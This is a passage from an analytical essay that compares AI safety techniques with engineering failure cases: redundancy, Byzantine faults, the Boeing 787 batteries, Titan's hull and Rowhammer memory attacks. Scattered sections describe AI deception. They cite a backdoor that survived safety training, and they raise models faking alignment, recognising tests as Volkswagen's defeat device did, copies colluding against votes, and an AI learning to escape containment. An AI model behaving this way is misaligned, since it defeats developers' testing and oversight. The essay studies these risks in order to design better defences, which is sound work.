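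Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven general conditions that might make them fail. Some of the techniques train a model on ratings from people or from another AI. One has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and another changes a model's internal representations directly. Another is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting in the world. The conditions include an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable product, a sudden jump in capability, and a model that learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.

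They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't give the actual odds of a joint failure. But they cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoor could remain even after training on human ratings, training on examples of good behaviour and training against adversarial prompts were combined. All three techniques adjust a model according to behaviour that somebody has managed to bring out, so they may all miss a behaviour with a secret trigger.

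They therefore recommend giving priority to techniques that fail under different conditions, often even when each is less reliable. This is ordinary engineering advice, sensible even for AI systems that don't search, but search makes it more urgent. If every protection misses the same small region of inputs, a random input will seldom fall there, while an optimizer that tries enough inputs may find the region and stay in it.

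Dung and Mai left out monitoring and access controls to keep their comparison manageable, although they consider both promising additions. These controls work from outside the model, so they may well keep working in conditions where the other techniques fail.

### What a clean test record proves

Most tests are meant to show that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

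(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure suggest that the system fails less often than about once in 1,000 uses.

The rule can require an impractical amount of testing even for machines with fixed hazards. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll notes that safety-critical systems usually have to fail less than once in ten million to a billion hours. A typical designer halfway through a career has spent less than 5,000 hours working directly with such systems. If nothing went wrong in that time, the rule would show only that the failure rate was below about six in 10,000 per hour, a limit at least 6,000 times too high. Showing that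 a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single machine. Engineers therefore also depend on models, redundancy and the experience of whole fleets.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble use. That assumption can fail by accident, as in one of Driscoll's stories about software. Engineers had tested two routines, A and C, with every possible combination of inputs and internal states. After someone made a trivial change to A, a third routine, B, began to malfunction. The fault was in C, which nobody had changed. Because of a numbering error, C had been changing bits in a distant part of memory, where the changes did no harm at first. The change to A shifted B's position, so that one of those bits now belonged to an instruction B needed. The tests of C had covered every input and internal state,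 but only with the other routines in their original positions in memory.

Volkswagen deliberately built cars that broke the assumption. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with a defeat device, software that used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A laboratory could have tested such a car 3,000 times and concluded that it broke the limit on fewer than one in 1,000 journeys, even though it routinely broke the limit on the road.

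Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars on ordinary roads. Engineers had written the software's rule in advance and the software did no searching of its own, so it couldn't find a new trick when testers changed their methods. An AI model that recognises tests could have learned to do so in training, without anyone writing a rule for it.

A search can also make the rule of three misleading even when models behave the same in tests as in use. Suppose developers train 1,000 versions of a model, each of which fails in 2% of uses. They test each version in 300 trials and keep those that never fail. About two versions will pass by luck. The rule suggests that each of these has a failure rate below 1%, but the true rate is 2%. The error arises because the developers judge the versions by the same results they used to select them. A fresh set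 of 300 trials would almost certainly reveal it, provided that the developers don't keep selecting versions until one passes the fresh set too.

### Engineers already plan for faults that look malicious

Engineers also know how to deal with failures that aren't random. People who design critical computer systems often plan for a component that behaves in the worst possible way. They call this problem Byzantine, after a story that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease told in 1982. Several generals besieging a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, but some may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues.

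Driscoll and his colleagues define a Byzantine fault as any fault that "presents different symptoms to different observers". It becomes a Byzantine failure if it makes the system lose an agreement it needs. Being strange or complicated isn't enough to make a fault Byzantine, and no intent to deceive is required.

Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Basil to attack, and Constantine tells Basil that the commander ordered a retreat. Basil can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or Constantine is lying. If Constantine is the traitor, Basil must obey the loyal commander, so he has to attack whenever he gets these messages. By the same reasoning, Constantine has to retreat if the commander told him to and Basil reports an order to attack. A traitorous commander can therefore make one of them attack and the other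 retreat.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three who receive orders tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice. If one of the three is the traitor, each of the other two hears the true order from both the commander and the other loyal general, so each follows it even if the traitor lies.

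A rough count shows how many units are needed to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Out of *n* units, the sound ones must be able to decide after hearing from only *n* − *f*, because the faulty ones may send nothing. But the silent units may be sound ones whose messages are late, and then *f* of the units heard from are faulty. The other *n* − 2*f* must outnumber those, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*. The smallest number that works is therefore 3*f* + 1, unless the units have extra help such as unforgeable signatures.

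Purely physical faults do behave this way. On 13 May 2008, while a Space Shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124, one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later another dropped out, and the last two disagreed during troubleshooting. Driscoll reports that nothing was wrong with the computers or the links between them. The cause was a crack through a diode in a separate box that sent them messages. The cracked diode acted as a capacitor, so the signal in each message built up gradually instead of starting at full strength. Small differences in the computers' receivers determined which of them could read the first bits. The box repeated the bad message 25 times a second.

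In an earlier laboratory incident, a technician fitted the wrong resistor to a Shuttle data line. Reflected signals formed a standing wave, with two of the four computers at its peaks and two at its still points, so the computers split two against two. As with the diode failure, no process was searching for a way to divide the computers.

Driscoll thinks no amount of redundancy is enough unless the system can tolerate faults like these. He is especially wary of mechanisms that let units vote out another unit that disagrees, because a Byzantine fault can make healthy units remove one another.

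He also describes a fault that got through a barrier much as a searcher might. A customer wanted to stop an electrical fault in one box from spreading to a second, and assumed that a faulty output would always stick at a constant value. The customer therefore relied on transformers, which block a constant signal but let a changing one through. During a laboratory test, an output did stick. The transformer then acted like a short circuit on the component driving it, whose protection kept tripping and resetting. This turned the constant signal into one that alternated 174,000 times a second, which could have disabled the second box, but Driscoll's team had added a filter against arbitrary noise because they didn't trust the customer's assumption.

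These cases are good evidence that physical faults aren't always simple or easy to contain. They also show that engineers have methods that don't depend on a fault being random. The 3*f* + 1 rule doesn't rely on what a faulty unit is likely to do, so it should protect just as well if an opponent controls that unit.

### Many copies of one model

The rule depends on *f*, the number of faulty units, which someone has to estimate. Designers of redundant hardware usually assume that separate units rarely break at the same time, but this can be wrong even for hardware. Driscoll describes a redundant military system in which three units shared one bulletproof enclosure. A capacitor in one unit exploded, and shards of its casing went through the other two.

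The assumption is much harder to defend for copies of a single AI model, because they have the same parameters. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, and any unintended aim that training gave one copy is present in all. If a company has four copies vote on whether a command is safe, it has enough units to tolerate one fault, but the number of faults may go straight from none to four. The same problem applies to the suggestion, in the discussion of Byrnes's essay, that a datacentre full of AI systems could survive a few bad ones. Copies might also cooperate against the vote, and Dung and Mai mention collusion as another condition that could defeat several techniques.

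A vote among copies of a model may still remove occasional slips. Companies usually let chance play some part in a model's output, so copies can give different answers to the same question. Giving each copy different information may also help. But agreement among copies is weak evidence that they don't share a mistake learned in training.

Engineers guard against shared faults by making the backup different from the main system. The Shuttle's main computers had a dissimilar backup, although Driscoll thinks switching to it probably wouldn't have helped in 2008 because the faulty box was outside the computers. An AI company could use another company's model as a checker, but models trained on similar text by similar methods may share some weaknesses. A short conventional program that blocks every command to delete a data backup is far less capable than another copy of the model, but it may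 be the better second barrier because it is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

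## Composites and batteries: whether physical fixes hold in new designs

When a design goes beyond engineers' experience, a fix that worked before may not hold, even though the laws of physics stay the same. The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries and the submersible Titan's carbon-fibre hull were both departures of this kind. Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 was less of one, since phones had used lithium-ion batteries for years. In all three cases, another failure followed after people responded to the first, although nothing in the product was searching for a weakness.

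### The Boeing 787's batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners aboard a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic opened the rear electronics bay and found a battery on fire. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing over Japan when its crew saw a battery warning and smelled something unusual. They landed at Takamatsu and evacuated the aircraft by its slides. Four passengers had minor injuries. Aviation authorities then grounded the 787.

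Each battery had eight cells. A lithium-ion cell contains long foil electrodes rolled up together, separated by a thin plastic film and soaked in a flammable liquid electrolyte. If the film fails at one spot, current flows directly between the electrodes and heats that spot. Above a certain temperature, the cell's materials react and give off more heat, which melts more of the film and speeds up the reactions. Engineers call this thermal runaway. The cell swells, bursts a safety disc and vents hot gas and electrolyte. Its heat may start the same process in the next cell.

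The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire. According to its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a cell began to heat itself at about 62°C. Boeing had set the battery's maximum operating temperature at 70°C. That limit had worked for the nickel-cadmium batteries in other aircraft, but it was too high for the new kind of battery.

Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The predicted rate came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 cells of a similar design in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. The NTSB considered the calculation of that rate normal practice, but found no documented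 comparison between the stresses on an industrial battery and those on an aircraft battery, which also goes through changes of altitude.

In 2006 GS Yuasa had also tested what a short circuit would do, by driving a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery. That cell smoked and its neighbours got warmer, but none of them vented, so Boeing assumed that a short circuit would destroy only the cell where it began. After the two incidents, investigators repeated the experiment under other conditions. One important difference was whether they electrically grounded the battery's metal case, as it is on the aircraft.

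| Test | Battery case | Temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Not grounded | About 10–15°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Not grounded | 30°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Grounded | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Grounded | 70°C | Yes |
| NTSB and the testing company UL | Not grounded | 70°C | Yes, to every cell |

These trials are few, but they suggest that either grounding or heat could be enough to make the runaway spread, and the 2006 test had neither. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) explains how grounding probably contributed at Takamatsu. The overheated cell swelled, melted the insulation around it and touched a metal bar. Current could then flow through the case to ground, and the resulting arcs helped the runaway spread.

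Boeing knew about the general danger. In 2006 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had pointed out that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to thermal runaway than older types. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and required protections that would make overcharging rarer than once in a billion flight hours. The Boston fire started with a short circuit inside a cell and had nothing to do with overcharging. Boeing had considered such short circuits and judged them to be much less serious.

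The spread of the fire is a poor example of what Downer calls an epistemic accident, because better tests would have revealed that it could happen. The short circuit is a better example. The NTSB traced it to cell 5 or cell 6, but the heat had destroyed the evidence of its cause. At GS Yuasa's factory, investigators saw welding that could scatter metal particles near open cells, and scans too coarse to show wrinkles in the electrodes. In a laboratory test, a riveted joint reached 157°C without the battery's sensors detecting the excessive heat. Any of these problems might cause a short circuit, but nobody could show that one of them had done so in Boston.

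### A steel box for an unexplained fire

Nobody could identify the cause, so Boeing could not remove it. In April 2013 the FAA approved a redesign with three layers of protection. Boeing changed the cells and their charging to prevent overheating, added insulation between the cells to stop a runaway from spreading, and put the battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure to protect the aircraft if it spread anyway. If the pressure inside the enclosure rose too high, a thin metal disc would break and let the gas out of the aircraft through a titanium duct.

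On 14 January 2014, a technician at Tokyo's Narita airport saw white smoke rising from under a parked 787. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that one cell had overheated and burst. The cell beside it had some heat damage but still worked, and the battery still had enough voltage for an aircraft to continue its flight. The electronics bay outside the enclosure was clean and undamaged.

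The enclosure therefore held, but because the insulation had stopped the runaway from spreading, it had to contain only one failed cell instead of the eight that failed at Boston. The evidence that it could contain eight had to come from Boeing's tests. The attempt to prevent overheating had failed. Three such events in fewer than 250,000 flight hours was still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

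The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau spent most of a year looking for the cause. Investigators took several of the other cells apart and found wrinkled electrodes, tiny metal particles and a speck of what might have been metallic lithium. They could not show that any of these had caused the short circuit, and the particles might have come from taking the cells apart. The bureau concluded that the aircraft had remained safe and asked Boeing to keep looking for improvements.

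So containment worked without a full explanation of the failures, but engineers still had to know what a failing cell does. They knew that it produces heat, gas, pressure and electric current, and could estimate how much of each the enclosure had to withstand. The original aluminium case had failed partly because Boeing had misjudged these effects. When engineers know the maximum effects of a hazard, they can design for them without knowing what will trigger it.

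This part of Boeing's success did not depend on the battery being passive. Even if an opponent could choose when each cell failed, the cells would contain only a limited amount of energy, and a box strong enough to withstand the worst failure of all of them together would still hold. The rules for Byzantine faults similarly work whether or not the faulty unit is hostile.

Other parts of the fix did depend on the battery not searching for weaknesses. The enclosure has connectors, a duct and a disc that must break at the right pressure. A worn seal or a maintenance mistake would weaken it for a while. A cell would fail during that period only by coincidence, but an opponent could wait for such a weakness. A battery also can't vary its heat or current to find out which connector gives way first. The two earlier battery fires did not make the battery at Narita any more likely to breach its enclosure.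 If an AI system could learn from failed attempts, or from accounts of other systems' attempts, its developers could not assume that past failures had made it no better at escaping.

It is also harder to determine the upper limit of what an AI system can do. Its developers can measure the electricity it uses, but they learn very little from that about what might happen if someone follows its advice or runs a program it has written. Boeing's approach is most useful for AI when developers can limit the possible effects from outside the system, as with the backup that a coding agent can't reach.

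The 787 somewhat supports the claim that people can run a system safely before they understand its failures, provided that the failures are survivable and someone can ground the fleet and contain the damage. It weakens the claim that testing reveals unknown failures, because the 2006 test gave false reassurance. The evidence is mixed on whether a failure stays fixed, since cells continued to overheat but the damage at Narita did not spread.

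### The Galaxy Note 7's two defects

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 on 19 August 2016, and people soon reported that their phones had caught fire. The company traced the problem to batteries from one of its two suppliers. On 2 September it announced that it would replace the affected phones with ones that used the other supplier's battery (Humrick, *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*, 2017). Some of the replacements also caught fire, and Samsung withdrew the phone. According to MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017), the recall covered 2.5 million devices and the losses came to more than $2 billion.

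Samsung's engineers investigated whether the phone itself was a common cause of both battery failures. They tested 200,000 phones and more than 30,000 batteries, according to Gizmodo, and found that neither the fast-charging circuit nor the connector was to blame. Kevin White, a scientist at the engineering firm Exponent, reported in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (2017) that the firm also examined the phone's design and electronics, as well as cells from both suppliers.

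The investigators found a different defect in each supplier's battery. The first supplier's battery had a casing that was too tight at an upper corner and had bent the electrodes there, which could bring them into contact. In the second supplier's battery, welding had left bumps of metal on a tab attached to the positive electrode, some tall enough to cross the gap and touch the copper foil of the negative electrode. Both defects caused short circuits, but correcting the shape of the casing would not have removed the bumps.

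The company removed one cause of fires, and fires returned from a similar cause that its remedy did not cover. Outwardly, this closely resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, but no process had tried several defects and kept the bumps because they caused fires. A list of failures and fixes may therefore look the same whether or not something is adapting. To tell the difference, we have to ask whether the second failure would have happened without the first fix.

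MPR News attributes the Note 7 batteries' problems partly to the rush to replace the original phones. If so, the exchange made the second round of fires more likely by putting pressure on the people making the batteries. The added risk would then have come from how people responded to the fix, as it does when they build behind a levee, and not from the physical hazard reacting to it.

Better checks could have caught both defects. *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation* reports that an X-ray could have revealed the first, and that finding the second would have required taking the battery apart. Samsung's quality checks did neither, but the company later added both to a new eight-point inspection. A defect that causes one fire in 100,000 phones will rarely cause a fire in a test that runs 1,000 phones, but it may be visible in many batteries that never catch fire, provided inspectors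 know roughly what a dangerous defect looks like.

The case weakens the claim that testing reveals unknown failures, at least when testers mainly check whether a product works. It also shows a limit of the claim that a failure once fixed stays fixed, since Samsung could permanently correct the defect in the first battery and still have phones that burned. The case gives only modest support to using a product before understanding its failures, because Samsung could take phones back after a fire but had to abandon the model.

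### Titan's hull

OceanGate built and operated the submersible Titan to take people to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,880 metres down, where the pressure is nearly 380 times that at the surface. On 18 June 2023, Titan's hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive.

The people sat inside a thick cylinder of carbon fibre with a titanium ring glued to each end and a titanium dome bolted to each ring. Carbon-fibre composite is many layers of fibre held together by resin or glue. It can be very strong along the fibres but much weaker where one layer joins the next. Neighbouring layers can separate, which engineers call delamination, and the separation may be invisible from outside.

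Delamination matters because a wall's stiffness in bending grows with the cube of its thickness. If a wall splits into two equal layers that can slide over each other, each has an eighth of the original stiffness, so together they have a quarter. The wall contains the same amount of material but buckles much more easily. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concluded that delamination and later damage led to local buckling, which destroyed the hull.

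This was Titan's second hull, and replacing the first had not solved the problem of delamination. OceanGate made the first hull in 2017 and retired it in 2019 after a pre-dive inspection found a crack. An NTSB exhibit shows that its layers had also separated in the middle of the wall. The replacement, built in 2020, had wrinkles and voids from manufacture. According to GeekWire, workers had ground bulges smooth after each inch or so of carbon fibre, and the wreckage had separated mainly between those one-inch layers.

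The second hull had strain gauges, which measured how much it deformed under pressure, and acoustic sensors, which picked up the sounds of damage inside the material. On 15 July 2022, at the end of dive 80, people heard a loud bang, which both kinds of sensor recorded. An NTSB engineer testified that the hull behaved differently afterwards (Fortune, 2024). An undamaged hull should deform in much the same way each time it reaches the same depth, so a lasting change in the strain readings suggests that the structure has changed.

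The NTSB concluded that the hull had probably delaminated at the end of dive 80 and that OceanGate should have taken it out of service immediately. The company didn't recognise the damage because it analysed the sensor data incorrectly. The hull suffered further damage after dive 82, but the NTSB could not determine its origin. The hull failed on dive 88, about eleven months after the bang.

OceanGate had also hoped the acoustic system would give the crew time to surface if the hull began to fail. According to *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, by Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB), nobody had tested whether the system would consistently give enough warning, and it did not work as intended on the last dive. Sensors can detect breaking fibres, but a useful alarm also requires knowing how much longer the hull will last. The clearest warning had come months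 earlier, when there was plenty of time to inspect or retire the hull.

### What nobody knew and what OceanGate ignored

Titan could serve as an example of a new material behaving unexpectedly, though that describes only part of what happened. Long investigations left some questions open. The NTSB could not explain the damage after dive 82. The Coast Guard's experts thought the collapse began either in the glued joint near the front dome or in the carbon fibre close by, according to The Maritime Executive.

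OceanGate could have answered other questions before it took passengers. The NTSB found that the company had not tested the hull well enough to know its strength and durability, which were probably much lower than it intended. OceanGate also didn't know how towing the submersible or storing it in different conditions might affect the hull. The U.S. Coast Guard's August report (2025) has separate sections on OceanGate's poor understanding of carbon fibre in the deep sea, its poor understanding of the glued joint, and its failure to identify how the design might fail.

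Some of the danger was already known. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Rush ignored repeated warnings about the submersible. The Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable. According to PortNews's summary of the Coast Guard's findings, OceanGate suppressed safety concerns, did not investigate anomalies from earlier dives, never had the hull certified, and stored it in conditions that probably weakened it.

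A company that tested its hull to destruction, understood its sensor data and retired the hull after dive 80 might have learned about delamination without losing anyone, so Titan is not proof that engineers cannot manage new materials. The case also doesn't show that fixed physical laws make new designs manageable by default. Those laws did not help OceanGate because it had not measured the hull's strength before taking passengers down.

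Titan is strong evidence against running a system before understanding how it fails, when the first serious failure will kill everyone aboard. It is more encouraging for the claim about testing, because the instruments did reveal a change. But measurements are most useful to people who have a model to compare them with, as Byrnes says of good engineering tests. Titan also weakens the claim that a fixed failure stays fixed, because the first hull was replaced and the second delaminated too.

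### Damage that builds up

Titan's hull was not the same object on every dive. This makes a record of successful dives much less reassuring than it appears. Imagine a hull that starts with twice the strength it needs and loses 1% of its remaining strength on each dive. Its strength before dive *n*, as a multiple of what it needs, is

2 × 0.99^(*n* − 1).

This first falls below 1 at *n* = 70, so the hull will complete 69 dives and collapse on the 70th. Anyone who treated the dives as independent trials would have concluded from the 69 successes that the risk on each dive was below about 4%, even though the next dive was certain to fail. Real damage is less regular, and a single event such as the bang on dive 80 may do more harm than many quiet dives.

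The hazard in Titan's hull changed over time, so safety on one dive did not imply safety on the next. Someone defending the engineering comparison could say that this makes Titan more like an AI system. But the damage depended on the hull's history and did not adapt to get around OceanGate's defences. If the company had installed better sensors and made the same dives, the layers would have separated in the same places and the cracks would have been just as loud.

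OceanGate's choices affected the damage. Diving put the hull under load, and towing or poor storage could weaken it. Even a dive to test the hull's safety could make it less safe. But all of these choices affected the hull through forces, temperature and moisture, which engineers can measure and reproduce on a spare hull, testing it to failure without anyone inside. A defence that changed none of these conditions would leave the damage unchanged, so the hazard still counts as fixed for this comparison.

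This reply seems right, and it explains why delamination can be both hard to predict and possible to study. It doesn't show that the study will be quick or that a company will pay for it. A finished AI model is in one respect easier to deal with than Titan's hull, because running it doesn't wear it out or change its parameters. That advantage disappears if developers resume training, and shrinks if the system keeps notes that affect how it handles later tasks. Earlier tests then become a poorer guide to the system in use, much as the early dives were a poor guide to dive 88.

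## Memory chips: one physical fault, with and without an attacker

Rowhammer, a fault in computer memory, can show how much more dangerous a fixed hazard becomes when someone looks for ways to trigger it. We can't learn this from the 787's batteries or Titan's hull, because nobody was trying to make them fail. Engineers first saw Rowhammer as a reliability problem, and security researchers then used it to take over computers. The same physical fault therefore belongs at both ends of the range from fixed hazard to opponent. This makes it close to a natural experiment, although memory chips also changed over the same years.

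### How one row disturbs another

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell with a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer has to refresh every cell, or restore its charge, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read or write any cell in it.

Manufacturers fit more memory on a chip by making the cells smaller and packing the rows closer together. Smaller cells hold less charge, and closer rows are harder to isolate. Activating a row makes some cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge faster. A few activations are harmless, but if a program activates a row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby may lose enough charge to change the bit it stores. The program has then altered data that it never accessed and may not have had permission to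 access.

Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the first detailed study in 2014. They tested 129 memory modules, small circuit boards that each carry several chips, made by three major manufacturers between 2008 and 2014. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) reports that 110 of them failed. The oldest of these dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 failed, which points to shrinking cells as the cause. The team could not examine the chips' internal devices, so it could only suggest three ways the disturbance might happen. At least two major manufacturers later confirmed all three as possible causes.

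*Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) notes that some people in the industry already knew about the fault in 2012. By then, manufacturers had been making vulnerable modules for about two years.

The 2014 study also found that once a cell has failed, it will very likely fail again under the same treatment. Engineers usually like repeatable faults because they are easier to study, but repeatability also helps attackers, who can plan around a cell that reliably fails in the same way. In 2015, Google's Project Zero security team used Rowhammer to give an ordinary program control of all of a computer's memory.

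### Protections and the searches that followed

Manufacturers could do little about chips they had already sold. Most computer makers increased the refresh rate, which used more energy, slowed the memory, and did not reliably stop attacks. For the next generation of memory, DDR4, chip makers built in a protection called target row refresh. The chip tracks rows that are activated many times and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only about 1 to 30 rows at a time.

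The makers advertised these chips as free of Rowhammer and kept the details of the protection secret. In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) tried every standard way of causing the fault on recent DDR4 modules, and none worked. They then studied how the protection behaved and wrote a program to search for new ways to cause the fault. The program found ways that worked on modules from all three major manufacturers and on 5 of 13 mobile phones.

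A year later, *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) examined more thoroughly how the protections worked, which led to tests tailored to each kind of chip. In *Poster: Blacksmith*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues described a better search program, which found about 2.6 times as many vulnerable modules as the best earlier method. They concluded that, after almost a decade, "we are perhaps in a worse situation than when Rowhammer was first discovered."

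DDR5, the current generation, resisted the existing methods. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found that its protection had far fewer gaps than DDR4's, but they still got past it. They gained full control of one ordinary computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds, a result made public in 2025. All the modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and were tested on only one type of processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*.

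| Study | Memory and test | Modules tested | Modules that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoongu Kim and colleagues, 2014 | DDR3, simple repeated activation | 129 | 110 |
| Frigo and colleagues | DDR4, known methods | 42 | 0 |
| Frigo and colleagues | The same modules, after a search | 42 | 13 |
| *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* | DDR4, conventional methods | 45 | 0 |
| *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* | The same modules, tailored methods | 45 | 45 |
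| Jattke and colleagues | DDR4, after a better search | 40 | 40 |
| Marazzi and colleagues | DDR5, a new method | 15 | 15 |

Researchers have since turned to the memory of graphics processors, on which most large AI systems run. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) lists three attacks of this kind from one 2026 security conference, and *GPUThor* (2026) is about attacking graphics processors whose memory has built-in error correction.

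### What changed when people searched

The two pairs of DDR4 tests are the most informative results because each pair used the same modules. Ageing, a bad batch or a new manufacturing process can't explain why 45 modules passed one set of tests and failed another. The only difference was that the researchers had learned what to try. As in the calculation about blocking routes one at a time, the protection reduced the failure rate under the old tests to zero but left much of the risk from someone searching for a way to cause failures.

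Comparisons between generations are less clear because the chips were also getting weaker. With the protection turned off, some DDR4 cells failed after 45,000 activations, compared with about 139,000 for the DDR3 chips in the 2014 study. By 2023 the figure was around 10,000. Some of the attackers' success therefore came from manufacturers making the cells smaller, much as engineers can bring back a structural weakness by trimming weight again.

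Ordinary programs seldom cause the fault because they aren't written to activate rows in harmful ways. In simulations reported in *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026), normal workloads stayed below the level at which the paper's proposed protection would need to act. But according to *Siloz*, by Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, some ordinary workloads already activate rows more than often enough to be able to flip a bit. The built-in protections seem to catch this kind of accidental overuse well, even though they fail against a careful search.

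So the claim that people can run a system before they understand its failures was roughly true of vulnerable memory when it ran only trusted programs. It was much less true for a cloud company that rents space on one machine to many strangers, where the same chip could be a serious risk.

Testing with a fixed list of known problems also has a poor record. Researchers found the remaining failures by running their own searches. The program that Frigo and colleagues wrote needed no details of the chip it was testing, although they had designed it using what they learned from other chips. A search can therefore be a useful test even without a model of the defence, and manufacturers could have run similar searches before advertising their chips as safe.

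### Defences with a bound

People got around these protections by finding new ways to activate rows. The physical effect by which activated rows disturb their neighbours did not change, so a permanent fix may still be possible if engineers can limit the disturbance itself instead of recognising the known ways of causing it.

*SoK* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2025) sorts 48 proposed hardware defences partly by the kind of guarantee they offer. A deterministic defence always prevents a row from receiving too many activations without a refresh. A probabilistic one makes that event extremely unlikely, and an empirical one has only withstood the attacks tried on it. Defences that combine counting with sampling have historically given only empirical guarantees, and researchers have often broken them.

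The 2014 study proposed a simple probabilistic defence called PARA. Every time the chip activates a row, there is a small chance *p* that it also refreshes a neighbour. If we take *p* as the chance of refreshing the particular neighbour at risk, the chance of *N* activations in a row without a refresh is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.001 and a cell that fails after 139,000 activations, this probability is less than one in 10^60. The attacker can't improve the odds by changing the order of activations, because each one is equally likely to trigger a refresh. The defence can therefore protect against methods that nobody has thought of, even if the attacker knows everything about it except the random numbers.

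The guarantee depends on the chip. If a cell fails after only 10,000 activations, the same *p* gives a chance of about one in 22,000, and an attacker who can make some 20 million activations a second would probably succeed within seconds. But engineers can use the formula to repair the defence, since raising *p* to 0.005 brings the chance below one in 10^21. They can do this without knowing what the attacker will do, as long as they know how weak the chip has become.

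Per-row activation counting, or PRAC, is a more direct approach that was recently added to the DDR5 standard. Each row has its own counter. When a counter reaches a limit, the chip signals the processor to wait while it refreshes the neighbouring rows. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says that current DDR5 systems don't yet support PRAC, so it has no record yet against real attackers.

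*MOAT* (Qureshi and Qazi, 2024) showed that counting each row's activations isn't enough by itself. Panopticon, the design that inspired PRAC, put rows that needed attention into a queue, but a row could receive more activations while it waited. In a version configured for a limit of 128, a row could reach about 1,150. *MOAT* also presented a version that keeps the total below a proven limit. It requests help when a counter reaches 64. The standard permits a few more activations before the chip gets that help, and an attacker can exploit them, but the design can still protect a chip whose cells fail after 99 activations.

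A defence made from sound parts can still contain a mistake, as in Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 processor. It normally counts activations in a small table and switches to random refreshes, like PARA's, when the table can't handle them. Each method is safe if a row starts with no unrefreshed activations, but after a switch a row may already have hundreds. Taneja and Qureshi calculated that an attack could cause a failure in about one second on average, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. Microsoft hasn't published the exact settings, so they inferred them, and the real figure may differ. Their remedy was to design the two methods and the switch together.

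These flaws differ from those in the secret protections because here researchers could compare a published design with the guarantee it was supposed to meet, find the step that didn't hold and correct it. Secrecy had not protected the earlier chips, since attackers could learn how the protection worked by experimenting on it.

### Limits of a bound

A proof about activations depends on knowing how many activations the cells can withstand, which manufacturers don't disclose. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) measured each of 317,985 rows on 212 DDR4 chips a thousand times. The lowest number of activations that caused a failure varied by at least 21% over time, and the weakest row in a bank in one measurement could be only the 213th weakest in another. A defence configured from one measurement could therefore allow an error even if its logic was perfect.

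This variation doesn't depend on what the defence does, so ordinary engineering can deal with it. Olgun and colleagues modelled a combination of error correction, periodic checks and larger margins for rows that had already failed. In the worst case, the expected time between uncorrectable errors rose from about 14,000 hours to about 18 million.

A bound also covers only the kind of failure it was proved for. In 2023 researchers reported another physical surprise, RowPress, in which a row that stays open for a long time disturbs its neighbours without many activations. The counting proof in *MOAT* does not cover RowPress, and engineers need other measures against it because even a perfect activation counter could not prevent it.

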